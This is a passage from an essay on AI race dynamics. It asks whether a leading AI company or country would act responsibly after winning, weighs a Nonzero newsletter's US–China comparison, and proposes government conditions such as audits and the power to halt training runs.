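Conduct may also change after a company wins. While companies compete, they need customers, staff and the goodwill of governments, which gives them a reason to look responsible. A company with a secure lead would need these less, but it would also be under less pressure to rush, so its conduct could improve instead. Nobody has observed a company in that position. The four companies that weakened their pledges to pause did so while competition was still intense. Their record shows that companies can back away from promises that become hard to keep, but not how they would behave after winning.

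Countries make the same argument about themselves. Nonzero, a newsletter on politics and technology, questions the common American view that the United States would use AI dominance more responsibly than China. It grants that China's authoritarian government is concerning, but points out that people usually judge the two countries by how they govern at home. China ranks above the United States if they are judged by attacks on other countries instead. Nonzero lists American military actions from Grenada in 1983 to Venezuela in 2026 that it considers illegal, and says that China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign nation since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

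This comparison is also selective because it leaves out smaller clashes, such as one in 1988 in which Chinese forces killed dozens of Vietnamese sailors. And a country's behaviour could change if it became much more powerful. But Nonzero is right that the choice of criteria can decide which country looks more responsible. It also warns that the losing side might take extreme measures to avoid subjugation. A rival's higher score is unlikely to reassure a country that expects to be dominated, especially if the rival chose the indicators.

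A government that still wants to back one developer should attach conditions that don't depend on the developer's rank. It could require outside audits, keep the power to stop a training run, and end its support if the developer weakens its safety commitments. These conditions should be in force before the developer has a secure lead, because afterwards it may be able to refuse them.
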